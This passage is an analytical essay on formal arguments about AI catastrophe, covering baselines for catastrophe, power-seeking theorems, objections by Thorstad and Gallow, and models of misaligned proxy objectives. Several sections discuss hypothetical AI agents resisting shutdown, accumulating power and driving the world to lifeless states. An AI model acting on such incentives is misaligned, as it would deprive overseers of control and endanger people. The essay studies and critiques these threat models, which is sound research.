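The post's main objection is that a preference ranking cannot settle comparisons between uncertain results. For example, one agent might have an even chance of getting the best or the third-best outcome, while another always gets the second-best. Which did better depends on how the gap between best and second-best compares with the gap between second-best and third-best, and a ranking doesn't show the size of either gap. Bits also cannot measure harm, since they use the optimizer's own ranking. An AI that wanted only an unusual pattern of street lamps could score the same 10 bits against the default as the toy world's AI that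 killed everyone. To tell the two apart, we need to value the outcomes by human preferences.

### Baseline value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund and colleagues, makes this change from bits to value. A designer has preferences about how the world develops, builds an agent and decides whether to deploy it. The researchers model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action, a table of probabilities for moving from any state to any other. They add one more table, $P_\emptyset$, for the case in which nobody deploys the agent. It need not match the table for any of the agent's actions, even one called "stay".

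Each state $s$ has a reward $r^*(s)$, which expresses how much the designer likes it. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step. If $S_0$ is the state of the world when the agent becomes available and $S^\emptyset_1, S^\emptyset_2, \ldots$ are the states that follow without it, the baseline value is

$$V^\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r^*(S^\emptyset_{t+1})\right].$$

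The expectation averages over the designer's uncertainty, both about the world and about which computer program would express their own preferences. Designers could in principle write that program, but they don't know what it would be until they do the work. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty, and because of it they treat even the designer's own reward function as random.

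Baseline value separates benefit from harm, because an agent that falls below it has made things worse than they would have been without the agent. Theoretical work on AI more often compares an agent with the best achievable performance, but an agent can fall well short of that and still do a great deal of good. Falling below the baseline is not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it.

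The definition therefore needs a second point to show how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. The worst achievable value is unsuitable because only an agent that set out to thwart the designer would produce it. People who cut down a rainforest usually have nothing against the animals living there. The result is catastrophic for the animals, but torturing them on purpose would be much worse. The usual worry about AI is a similar indifference, so Marklund and colleagues look for a point that represents it. To find one, they ask how the default course differs from one unrelated to human preferences.

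### What the present state reveals about human preferences

One reason to measure departure from the default trajectory is that people have already spent a long time changing the world to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) based an algorithm on this observation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room for some time. Relatively few ways of moving around would have left it whole, so the robot can infer that Alice cares about it.

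The algorithm considers different reward functions that Alice might have. For each set of reward parameters $\theta$, it works out how probable the observed state $s_0$ would be if Alice had been acting on that reward for a given number of steps, and chooses the parameters that make the observed state most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The robot then combines this inferred reward with its explicit instructions.

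Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in several small grid environments. In one, the robot walked around the vase. In another, it had no instructions, but two apples lay in a basket that had started out empty, and it correctly went to pick more. The robot failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence of what Alice wanted. With the vase in the same place, it succeeded when it did not know where Alice had started and had to consider routes that passed the vase. The researchers gave the algorithm the rules of each environment and a hand-written list of relevant features. The tests therefore show that the present state can contain information about preferences, but not how much of it an AI could extract from the real world.

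The same experiments show why the baseline should be the world's default course rather than its initial state. One environment contained a toy train that ran along a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. A robot that avoided any difference from the initial state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Penalizing departures from what would have happened without the robot's interference prevented this. But it also kept the robot from doing things people wanted, such as picking apples or fetching a battery that would have kept a train running, because these were departures too.

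Marklund and colleagues argue that the default course is related to human preferences, first because of the information in the present state and second because people will go on acting. If people keep repairing and building things, later states will also tend to suit them, and may suit them better than the present one.

The third reason is that human needs fit the conditions on Earth, which Marklund and colleagues explain by the fact that humans evolved there. People want oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere contains it, though nobody put it there for them. Shah and colleagues had noticed that their algorithm would miss this preference, because it infers preferences from what Alice did, and the atmosphere has remained breathable in spite of human action. This third reason probably covers much of the volume argument, since air and a tolerable temperature are among the most obvious things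 a random arrangement of matter would lack.

### Orthogonal value and the scale of catastrophe

Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of the world that lacks this connection. Formally, it is

$$V^\perp = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r^*(S^\perp_{t+1})\right],$$

where the states $S^\perp_t$ are independent of $r^*$ and come from the simplest possible probability distribution. "Simplest" means that the shortest computer program can describe it. The orthogonal course could, for instance, be a fresh uniform draw from the whole state space at every step.

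Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

The right-hand side starts at baseline value for $\eta = 0$ and falls to orthogonal value for $\eta = 1$. As long as baseline value is the higher of the two, we can rearrange the inequality to find the largest $\eta$ that satisfies it:

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{V^\emptyset - V}{V^\emptyset - V^\perp}.$$

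We can call this quotient the degree of the catastrophe. It is the share of the gap between the two values that the agent has destroyed. An agent that does worse than an unrelated course has a degree above 1, and one that improves on the default has a negative degree. $V$ is an expected value that the designer could in principle estimate before deployment.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also use the term "η-catastrophic", but their $\eta$ is a fixed level of human value. In their model, an optimizer starts from an initial distribution over states, which it leaves unchanged if it has no optimizing power. One version gives state $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)e^{kg(x)}$, where $p$ is the initial distribution, $g$ is the agent's value function and $k$ is its power. A value function is η-catastrophic if pursuing it takes expected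 human value to $\eta$ or below as $k$ grows without limit. This must hold for every initial distribution that gives each state some chance, so the verdict doesn't depend on the course the world was on. In a full catastrophe, $\eta$ is the human value of the worst possible state, a standard that Marklund and colleagues reject because it fits malice better than indifference.

Cross and colleagues' railway example also exposes a weakness of the relative scale. An AI sets two switches at a junction where two trains arrive. Humans value the four possible results at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. Suppose both would go straight without the AI, and the orthogonal course is a uniform draw from the four results. The baseline value is then 0.9, and the orthogonal value is the average of the four, 0.5. If the AI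 needlessly turns the first train, the degree is (0.9 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25, which would make a delay worse than a complete catastrophe. The scale gives sensible values only if the orthogonal course is terrible, which is not the case in a world with four states.

### The gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values in a world that is only slightly richer, a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The grid wraps around, so leaving at the right edge leads back to the left. One square, $S^+$, is the best place to be, and another, $S^-$, is the worst. Both are equally likely to be anywhere. The reward for being on square $s$ is

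$$r^*(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(s,S^+)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - \exp\left(-\frac{d(s,S^-)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma = 5$, and $d$ is the number of steps from one square to another. The reward is close to 1 at the best square and close to −1 at the worst, provided they are far apart. It is near 0 on squares far from both.

The starting square is random but tends to be close to the best one, as if somebody had already been improving the world. The researchers draw a maximum distance from a binomial distribution with 48 trials and a success probability of 0.2, which has a mean of 9.6 steps. They then pick a random starting square within that distance of the best square. Without an agent, the world stays where it is with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves one step closer to the best square. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10 in total.

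Orthogonal value is exactly 0. To someone who does not know where the best and worst squares are, every square is as likely to be near one as the other, so its expected reward is zero. Any course independent of their positions therefore also has an expected value of zero, whether it jumps all over the grid or never leaves one corner.

The baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 is what the world would be worth if it stayed on its starting square forever, which corresponds to what past activity has achieved. The other 3.7 comes from the world's continued movement towards the best square, which corresponds to what later activity would add.

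An agent that takes control of the grid and always chooses "stay" preserves everything achieved so far but stops all further progress. It is worth 4.1, so under this split its degree is 3.7 / 7.8, or about 0.47, which is almost halfway to orthogonal value even though the agent breaks nothing. This may seem harsh, but it is reasonable if future progress is as valuable as the calculation assumes. "Catastrophic" then covers missed gains as well as destruction, and anyone arguing about human extinction has to distinguish the two.

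The researchers describe their choice of distributions as quite arbitrary. The gap is positive because they placed the start near the best square and had the world drift towards it. If the start were near the worst square and human activity tended to make things worse, baseline value would be negative, though they call such cases contrived. The example therefore illustrates the definition but provides no evidence that the real world's default course is good, a claim that depends on the three reasons above. The researchers also concede that it's unclear whether a human designer would regard any path through this grid as a catastrophe.

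### Minecraft and the simplest distribution

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build with blocks, as an example of a world in which a catastrophe would be recognizable. They consider a space 1,000 blocks long, wide and high. Each of its billion cells has 440 possible contents, so the space has $440^{10^9}$ possible states. A human has long been building a city there and may now deploy an AI to help. The designer has an ideal city in mind and also a most hated one, in which every building looks like a giant spider.

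A uniform draw from these states would almost certainly contain no giant spider and no recognizable park or building. From the designer's point of view, it would undo everything the human had built, but it would not be nearly as bad as what a hostile agent could create.

The definition asks for the simplest distribution rather than the uniform one because, according to Marklund and colleagues, the distribution's simplicity is what matters. A uniform draw is bad for this reason, not because it is spread out. A program that fills every cell with air is also very short, and it puts all its probability on a single state, which has no city either. Independence from the designer's preferences alone would not be enough. A program could contain a complete, block-by-block plan of a pleasant town. The plan would be the same whatever the designer wanted, so it would be formally independent of $r^*$,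 yet most designers might be happy with it. Requiring a short program excludes such a plan.

In Python, the expression for the uniform distribution over Minecraft states takes 12 symbols, ignoring the parts that every such program shares, so the simplest distribution takes at most 12. A program that made either desirable cities or the worst ones likely would presumably have to describe some of their features, such as parks or spider-shaped buildings, and 12 symbols leave very little room for such descriptions. The researchers conclude that every distribution this simple is very probably catastrophic but much better than the worst case. They call the argument informal because they have not checked all the short programs.

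A theorem in the paper's appendix supports the general idea. Let $C(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces state $x$, let $C(p)$ be the length of the shortest program for a distribution $p$, and let the programming language have $|\Sigma|$ symbols. Then

$$p(x) \le |\Sigma|^{-(C(x) - C(p) - 2\log C(p) - c)},$$

where the logarithm has base $|\Sigma|$ and $c$ is a constant that depends on the language. To see why, list the states in order of their probability under $p$. Anyone who has the program for $p$ can identify $x$ by giving its place in this list. If $x$ has no short description, its place must be a large number, because otherwise the program and the place together would be one. The state in place $i$ cannot have a probability above $1/i$, since the $i$ most likely states would otherwise add up to more than 1. So in a language with 100 symbols, each additional symbol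 in the shortest description of a city divides the maximum probability by 100.

This holds in every programming language that meets a weak condition, but the lengths and the constant differ between languages. One could construct a language in which the best possible Minecraft city has the shortest description of all states. A very simple distribution could then put all its probability on that city, and orthogonal value would no longer be a loss. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all common languages to give the same result. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason that states with short descriptions in common languages are unlikely to be desirable.

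The choice of language therefore matters here, as the choice of list does for the uniform measure, but it distorts the result less. Including street lamps in a description of a planet is an ordinary choice, and it was enough to skew the count of inhabited states. A language would make a good city simpler to describe than empty air only if someone had built the city into it.

### The scale applied to the toy world

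The toy world has no rewards at successive steps, so we can score it once, at the fixed later date, as 1 if humans are alive and 0 if not. Baseline value is then the default chance of survival, 0.99. If the orthogonal course is a uniform draw from all possible states, orthogonal value is about 0.001, the share of states that contain humans. The gap is about 0.989.

| What happens | Expected value | Degree |
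|---|---|---|
| An AI makes survival certain | 1 | −0.01 |
| Nobody deploys the AI | 0.99 | 0 |
| An AI adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| A random draw from the reachable states | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A random draw from all states | 0.001 | 1 |
| An AI brings about one of the 16 lifeless states | 0 | 1.001 |

The draw from the reachable states scores 0.75, which is (0.99 − 0.25) / 0.989. The AI that pursues the 16 lifeless states scores very slightly above 1, because a random draw would have had a small chance of including people. Since the score measures only survival, no outcome can count as worse than extinction, so a malicious AI would be rated no worse than an indifferent one here.

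Because the measure uses expected values, the one percentage point of additional extinction risk in the third row has a degree of only 0.01. With a finer scoring, an AI that was certain to destroy a hundredth of the value at stake would have the same degree. Anyone who thinks extinction calls for special caution would have to express this in the rewards or look at the probabilities separately.

The definition needs both the volume argument's baseline and its critics' baseline. The default course marks the zero point, so an agent gets no blame for what would have happened anyway. A course unrelated to human preferences marks the far end of the scale and shows how much there is to lose. In the toy world, this course is the volume argument's uniform draw, but the definition does not use it to predict what an AI will do.

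This separation was deliberate. In their March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues placed the lower end at the value a highly capable agent would achieve by optimizing a reward function unrelated to human preferences. They later gave this up because it made the definition depend on what such an agent would bring about. The definition now leaves open whether capable agents with faulty goals fall towards orthogonal value, though it can help to state the question.

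Once human-containing states are rare, making them rarer adds almost nothing to the size of a possible loss on this scale, while the prospects of the world without the AI affect it a great deal. If the share of human-containing states in the toy world were one in $10^{30}$ instead of one in 1,024, and everything else stayed the same, the degree of the draw from the reachable states would change from 0.748 to 0.747. If the default chance of survival were 0.5 instead of 0.99, the degree would drop to 0.50.

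The agent also may not be able to reach the far end of the scale. A state drawn uniformly from the toy world is almost always unreachable. In the gridworld, a uniform orthogonal course jumps across the grid at every step, but the agent can move only one square at a time.

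## The case for counting only reachable outcomes

An agent cannot choose a state that none of its actions lead to, however highly its goal ranks that state. A count meant to predict the agent's choice can therefore leave such states out. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alexander Turner described an AI that considers a range of outcomes it could bring about, grades them by some rule and picks the best. Turner thought only "a very small set of objective functions" would lead it to pick an outcome that was not catastrophic.

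Counting only reachable outcomes is a compromise between the other two baselines. It accounts for where the world is now, which the uniform measure over all possible states ignores, and for the fact that the agent selects outcomes by its own goal, which a forecast of the world without the agent leaves out.

### The relabelling derivation with fewer states

Suppose an agent can bring about $n$ of the possible states, and $k$ of those contain humans. If every relabelling of its ranking is equally likely, the symmetry that applied to the whole state space also applies to the reachable states alone. Each of them ranks above the other reachable ones with probability $1/n$, and

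$$P(\text{the agent's choice contains humans}) = \frac{k}{n}.$$

In the toy world, this fraction is 1,024 / 4,096, or 25%. This result is much weaker than the uniform measure's 0.1%, but it would still be a very good reason not to deploy the agent, since people have a 99% chance of survival without it.

The formula counts only the outcomes an agent can choose, not all those its actions might cause. A clumsy robot could cause any of a thousand messes without being able to choose which one. Tarsney accounts for this by treating each of an agent's options as a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) and measuring the agent's power by the set of lotteries it can obtain.

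An agent's options also depend on what it knows. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win next week's lottery, even though some course of action would lead you to buy the winning ticket. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* illustrates this with an environment that has five final states. Three are easy to find, but each of the other two requires one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. In practice, an agent that explores at random will learn to reach only the first three. If each final state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of three has an average reward of 3/4, and the best of five has an average reward of 5/6. An agent can therefore enlarge its set of reachable outcomes by learning how its environment works.

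### What happens as the agent grows stronger

The reachable baseline matches the default trajectory for an agent with no influence and the uniform measure for an agent that can reach every state. An agent with no influence can only let the world take its default course, so in the toy world people survive with probability 0.99.

Between these extremes, the figure does not have to fall steadily. Suppose an early version of the toy world's AI can reach 1,024 states, 64 of which contain humans. It then learns to make vaccines and deflect asteroids, so it can also reach the rest of the states that contain humans, along with many lifeless ones.

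| States the AI can reach | With humans | Chance that its choice contains humans | Highest chance possible with this many reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 25% | 25% |
| 65,536 | 1,024 | about 1.6% | about 1.6% |
| 1,048,576 (all) | 1,024 | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |

The chance rises at first because 960 of the 3,072 new states contain humans, a larger share than among the old ones. New abilities lower the chance only if a smaller share of the states they add contain humans than of the states the agent could already reach. Once the agent can reach every state that contains humans, adding more states must lower the chance.

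The last column gives a limit that holds whatever order the abilities arrive in. If $h$ states contain humans, at most $h$ of an agent's $n$ reachable states do, so the chance is at most $h/n$. This is the best argument for thinking that the reachable count ends up close to the uniform one. A defender of the volume argument only has to show that the agent can reach many more states than there are states with humans in them, not that it can reach every state.

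That condition is demanding if states are arrangements of atoms. If each of the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a parked Toyota Corolla could sit in either of two positions without harming anybody, the car alone would account for $2^{10^{29}}$ different states with humans in them. An agent that makes a billion yes-or-no decisions can choose among at most $2^{10^9}$ courses of action, which is far fewer. It might be powerful enough to kill everyone and still be far from the point where the limit applies. The convergence therefore holds for coarse states, which differ in ways the agent can control, but not for the atomic arrangements that made human life look so rare.

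Tarsney similarly concludes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney considers such power arguably impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. How informative this result is depends on whether an AI has a realistic chance of getting such power. It is relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it wants.

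### Sets of reachable futures

The formal study of reachable outcomes in this debate goes back to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. Their setting is a Markov decision process with the rewards left blank. Each policy, or complete rule for choosing actions, produces a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted:

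$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state occupied at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The set of all such lists represents the futures open to the agent. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first.

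The paper also defines "most" precisely. An action $a$ tends to be optimal over another action $a'$ if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour $a$ over $a'$ as favour $a'$ over $a$. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds for every discount factor if the futures available after $a$ contain a copy of those available after $a'$, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions.

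The main example is an environment with a shutdown state, a left room and a right room. An agent that enters a room cannot leave it. Each room has two spots besides the entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay on either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay on the lower spot but must leave the upper one as soon as it arrives.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of each spot on the left with those of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better. The agent can now do on the right everything it could have done on the left, for the same reward. Each reward function that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. Some that favour the right have no partner, because the agent can stay on the upper spot only on the right. Shutting down offers a single future, and both rooms contain a copy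 of it.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, then going right is best with a probability of about 47%, going left with about 29% and shutting down with about 24%. So the agent usually avoids shutdown, but mostly because shutting down is one option among several, and the margin depends on how many other options there are.

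The theorem is about options rather than people, but we can apply its reasoning to survival. In the toy world, the AI can reach 3,072 lifeless states and 1,024 with humans, so the lifeless states contain three separate copies of the set with humans. With 65,536 reachable states, they contain 63 copies. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a general result of this kind, in which a greater proportion of a decision-making procedure's settings lead it to seek power as the power at stake increases. Turner extends the theory from optimal agents to many other procedures whose targets can be changed by changing a parameter, and observes that useful methods for training AI often have this property.

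Turner and colleagues say outright in the original paper that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their definition of "most" weights every relabelled reward function equally, although developers are more likely to specify some than others and usually try to specify good ones. Real agents also seldom act optimally or see the whole state of the world.

An optimal action also need not be the one that gives the agent the most power. In an example from the paper, one action leads to a position with access to three final states, and another leads to a position with access to only two of them. The first position gives the agent more power, meaning a higher average reward across possible goals (3/4 against 2/3). Yet the second action is better two times out of three, because going through the first position would usually be a detour.

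### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad first asks what these theorems contribute to the argument that AI will disempower humanity. That argument depends on the premise that many intelligent agents would pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower people. This premise is much stronger than the claim that power would help them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

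According to Thorstad, the theorems support a different premise, that an agent will resist being shut down. This gives us no reason to expect the agent to have a catastrophic goal, since an agent that wants to save whales also has a reason to keep itself running. The premise would matter if we knew the agent's goal was catastrophic, because it would answer the suggestion that we could turn the agent off. Turner and colleagues do suggest a link. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results.

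I think this objection succeeds against the argument about shutdown but mostly does not apply to the reachable version of the volume argument. Someone who compares 3,072 lifeless outcomes with 1,024 others is directly counting outcomes for people, so the comparison does not depend on whether the AI resists being turned off.

The Dreamland example is more serious because it is an objection to the counting itself. In the example with random rewards, suppose that ten sheep-counting states replace the shutdown state and that the agent can stay in any of them. Entering Dreamland is then best with a probability of about 76%, compared with 24% for the single shutdown state. The probability drops to 15% for the right-hand room and 8% for the left-hand room, although nothing in either room has changed. Treating the ten states as near-duplicates would avoid this result, but it would mean giving up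 the count of reachable outcomes.

Tarsney's work suggests a reply for the original case of shutdown. An agent that stays on can often get the same results as one that is off by doing nothing. If so, its options include everything that shutdown offers and more, however many states we count. Tarsney proves that when one set of options strictly includes another, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose the larger set. Dreamland is no counterexample, because an agent that stays out cannot count sheep there. The reply preserves a reason to avoid being turned off, but it does not justify comparing the sizes of sets that have different members.

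Thorstad's third objection, which underlies the example of helping or robbing an old lady, is that relabelled goals tell us little about an actual agent. If an agent values being shut down at 3, each spot in the left-hand room at 2, each spot in the right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0, it will shut itself down. If we reassign these eight values to the eight states in every distinguishable way, shutting down is the uniquely best long-run choice in only about 19% of cases. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other 81% do not affect its behaviour. They would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values, and the model does not represent training or learning.

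A defender can point to Turner's extension. If the same training method can aim an AI at many different targets, then it could produce the relabelled goals. This makes them relevant, but it doesn't make them equally likely. Developers choose the settings, and nobody has shown that their mistakes are spread evenly over the alternatives. The 25% for the toy world depends on the assumption of equal likelihood just as much as the 0.1% did.

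### Gallow on keeping options open

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has a random goal. Sia's desires for different possible worlds are independent of each other. We have no reason to expect any world to satisfy Sia better than another, and the strength of Sia's desire for a world is as likely to be a given distance above the average as the same distance below it. Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

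If an action could lead to many states and the AI cannot choose among them, the number of those states is irrelevant. Suppose the toy world's AI has only two buttons, one leading to a random one of the 3,072 lifeless states and the other to a random one of the 1,024 states with humans. The AI is then equally likely to press either, so the probability that people survive is 50% rather than 25%.

Gallow finds some biases when Sia has more than two options. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. An act that could lead to many different worlds has an expected value close to the average, so it is rarely the best or worst option. She also has some tendency to preserve her present desires, since a future self with different desires might make choices she would not now want.

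A third bias, the one closest to the theorem about keeping options open, favors acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a series of prizes, one per day. She can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and her desires for them are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has a 10% chance of being the best. She will therefore wait on the first day with a probability of 90%, even though she is equally likely to prefer the first prize or any particular later one when comparing just the two.

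Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or towards eliminating people. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. If Sia settles on a complete plan in advance, she is more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents constantly give her new decisions to make. Even if there were a bias towards extinction, it might only make extinction somewhat more likely than some alternatives, without making it likely.

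Irreversibility is another reason to doubt that keeping options open leads to killing people. If the toy world's AI kills everyone immediately and cannot bring anyone back, it can then reach only 3,072 states. If it waits, and loses nothing by waiting, it can still reach all 4,096. Waiting is then better under a quarter of the rankings and worse under none. Turner and colleagues similarly observe that optimal agents tend not to break a vase straight away. But this protects people only until the AI settles on an outcome, and three quarters of the rankings still put a lifeless state first. An AI might also have good reasons not to wait, for instance if people were likely to stop it.

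Defenders of the usual view have replied that Gallow's models leave out the actions that matter. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, a forum version of the paper, proposed a richer model with a million time steps, a world described by 1,000 numbers and a random utility function over the whole history. The agent could spend its early steps acquiring resources, technology or intelligence, which would give it finer or more extensive control later, and the commenter expected most such agents to do so. This is compatible with Gallow's result about pairs of acts. Any two plans can be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the plans that could come out best begin by gaining control, just as nine of the ten prizes require waiting on the first day.

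Gallow replied to commenters that two biases oppose each other in such cases. More plans begin with an action that opens up choices, but the results of those plans are harder to predict, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger, and asked critics of the assumption about random desires what distribution they would use instead. The commenter's model plausibly describes the real situation, but the commenter only said how they expected it to behave and did not prove it.

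Any measure of options is also limited in what it can predict. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one it chooses and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent satisfied with every outcome but one prefers the first situation, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We cannot say which situation an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to prefer without knowing how common each kind of agent is.

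### Does the restriction settle how to divide up states?

Counting only reachable outcomes removes one source of arbitrariness. If an AI has no influence over street lamps, describing their settings in finer detail doesn't add to its options. For a weak agent with a few buttons, the list of options is fairly easy to agree on.

The problem returns as the agent gains control. Suppose every human-containing state in the toy world has ten street lamps, each of which the AI can switch on or off, and the lifeless states have none. The AI can then reach 1,048,576 states with humans and 3,072 without, so the survival figure rises from 25% to 99.7%, the same figure the lamps produced for the planet with four states. If the AI could instead rearrange boulders on the lifeless planet, the figure would fall towards zero. The restriction therefore helps least with very capable agents, which are the ones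 the volume argument is about.

Tarsney's comparison of options by inclusion depends less on how finely we divide outcomes. If one set of options includes another, it still does after we merge outcomes that seem alike, although the two sets may become equal. Splitting outcomes, however, can break the inclusion. Gallow argues that real agents can care about how a result comes about, so a full description of an outcome has to record what the agent did. An AI that wants to calculate digits of $\pi$ may prefer not to interrupt its work to take humanity's atoms, even if it would end up with the same number of digits either way. But if outcomes record the agent's actions, being turned off and staying on but doing nothing are different outcomes. Neither set of options then includes the other, so we have to compare them by relabelling and counting again.

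Even where inclusion holds, it supports only modest predictions. It can explain why the toy world's AI would rather keep all its options than lose a quarter of them, but not what the AI eventually does with them. The chance of a lifeless world is 75% on the original list and 0.3% on the list with street lamps.

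## Whether optimizing the wrong target takes the world off its default course

On the world's default course, people will probably still be alive for some time. The tiny share of possible states that contain people therefore matters only if something moves the world into the others. The volume argument assumes that a strong optimizer with an unrelated target would do this. But such an optimizer might reach its target without disturbing people much, or lose almost nothing by leaving them alone. Several mathematical models give conditions under which pursuing the wrong target does take the world far from where it started, so it matters a lot how realistic those conditions are.

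### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its proxy objective as far as it can.

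Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective covers only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no score can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls. Once all the attention goes to revenue and engagement, they score about 7.1 each and the others score zero. The total is then 14.1, below the 16 it would have been without the system.

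Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. They also show that, roughly, the damage has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any given level.

In these results, people lose out because the robot always has a use for the resources that the omitted attributes take up, not because good states are rare. If the robot could hold those attributes constant while it worked, a suitably chosen proxy would rise only when human utility rose too. The human could also prevent the loss by replacing the proxy objective at regular intervals, provided the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and lets the human make the replacements.

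### Errors in an otherwise good objective

Cross and colleagues extend this work to proxies that include every attribute people value. In one of their models, the AI always prefers more of each attribute but may trade them off at different rates than people do. A strong optimizer will then end up on the frontier, the set of states where increasing one attribute means reducing another. If the attributes have limits, some proxy of this kind lowers human value to $\eta$ or less exactly when the frontier includes a point that people value at $\eta$ or less.

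Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier includes the point where it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Optimizing some proxy that rewards satisfaction still leads there. Similarly, an AI that values living people along with other things could leave nobody alive if removing everyone would allow more of something else. A complete catastrophe, in which the AI brings about the worst possible state, can happen only if that state lies on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but unnatural.

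Another of their models has finitely many states. Training ensures that the AI's values differ from human values on at most a share $\beta$ of them, with every state counted equally. If people consider no state perfect, one error is enough for a catastrophe, because the AI can agree with them about every state except the worst and give that one the highest possible value. In the railway example, this AI would value the three harmless switch settings exactly as people do but aim for the crash.

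If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those and usually one more. Suppose that in the toy world the 1,024 states with humans are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about 1,025 of the 1,048,576 states, or less than 0.1%. It could be wrong about every state that contains people and still agree with human values on 99.9% of states. States with people are so rare that a test that sampled states uniformly would hardly ever check them.

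The third model suggests that fixing this by testing the important states more often would be difficult. In this model, a state is a point with a fixed number of coordinates, such as the positions of atoms in a bounded space, and values vary continuously between 0 and 1. Researchers can choose any probability density over states, and training guarantees that the AI's value function rarely differs from the human one by more than a small tolerance on states drawn from it. However strict they make this guarantee, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy it. Cross and colleagues construct one by nearly copying the human value function and adding a spike at the worst state, so narrow that the test almost never samples it. As optimizing power grows without limit, the world ends up at the spike.

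This assumes that the optimizer can find and reach the spike, because the model's starting distribution gives every state a nonzero probability. An agent that could not get to the spike from the present world would not bring it about.

The results also show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point this out and expect the most natural proxies under a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how probable this makes any particular function depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

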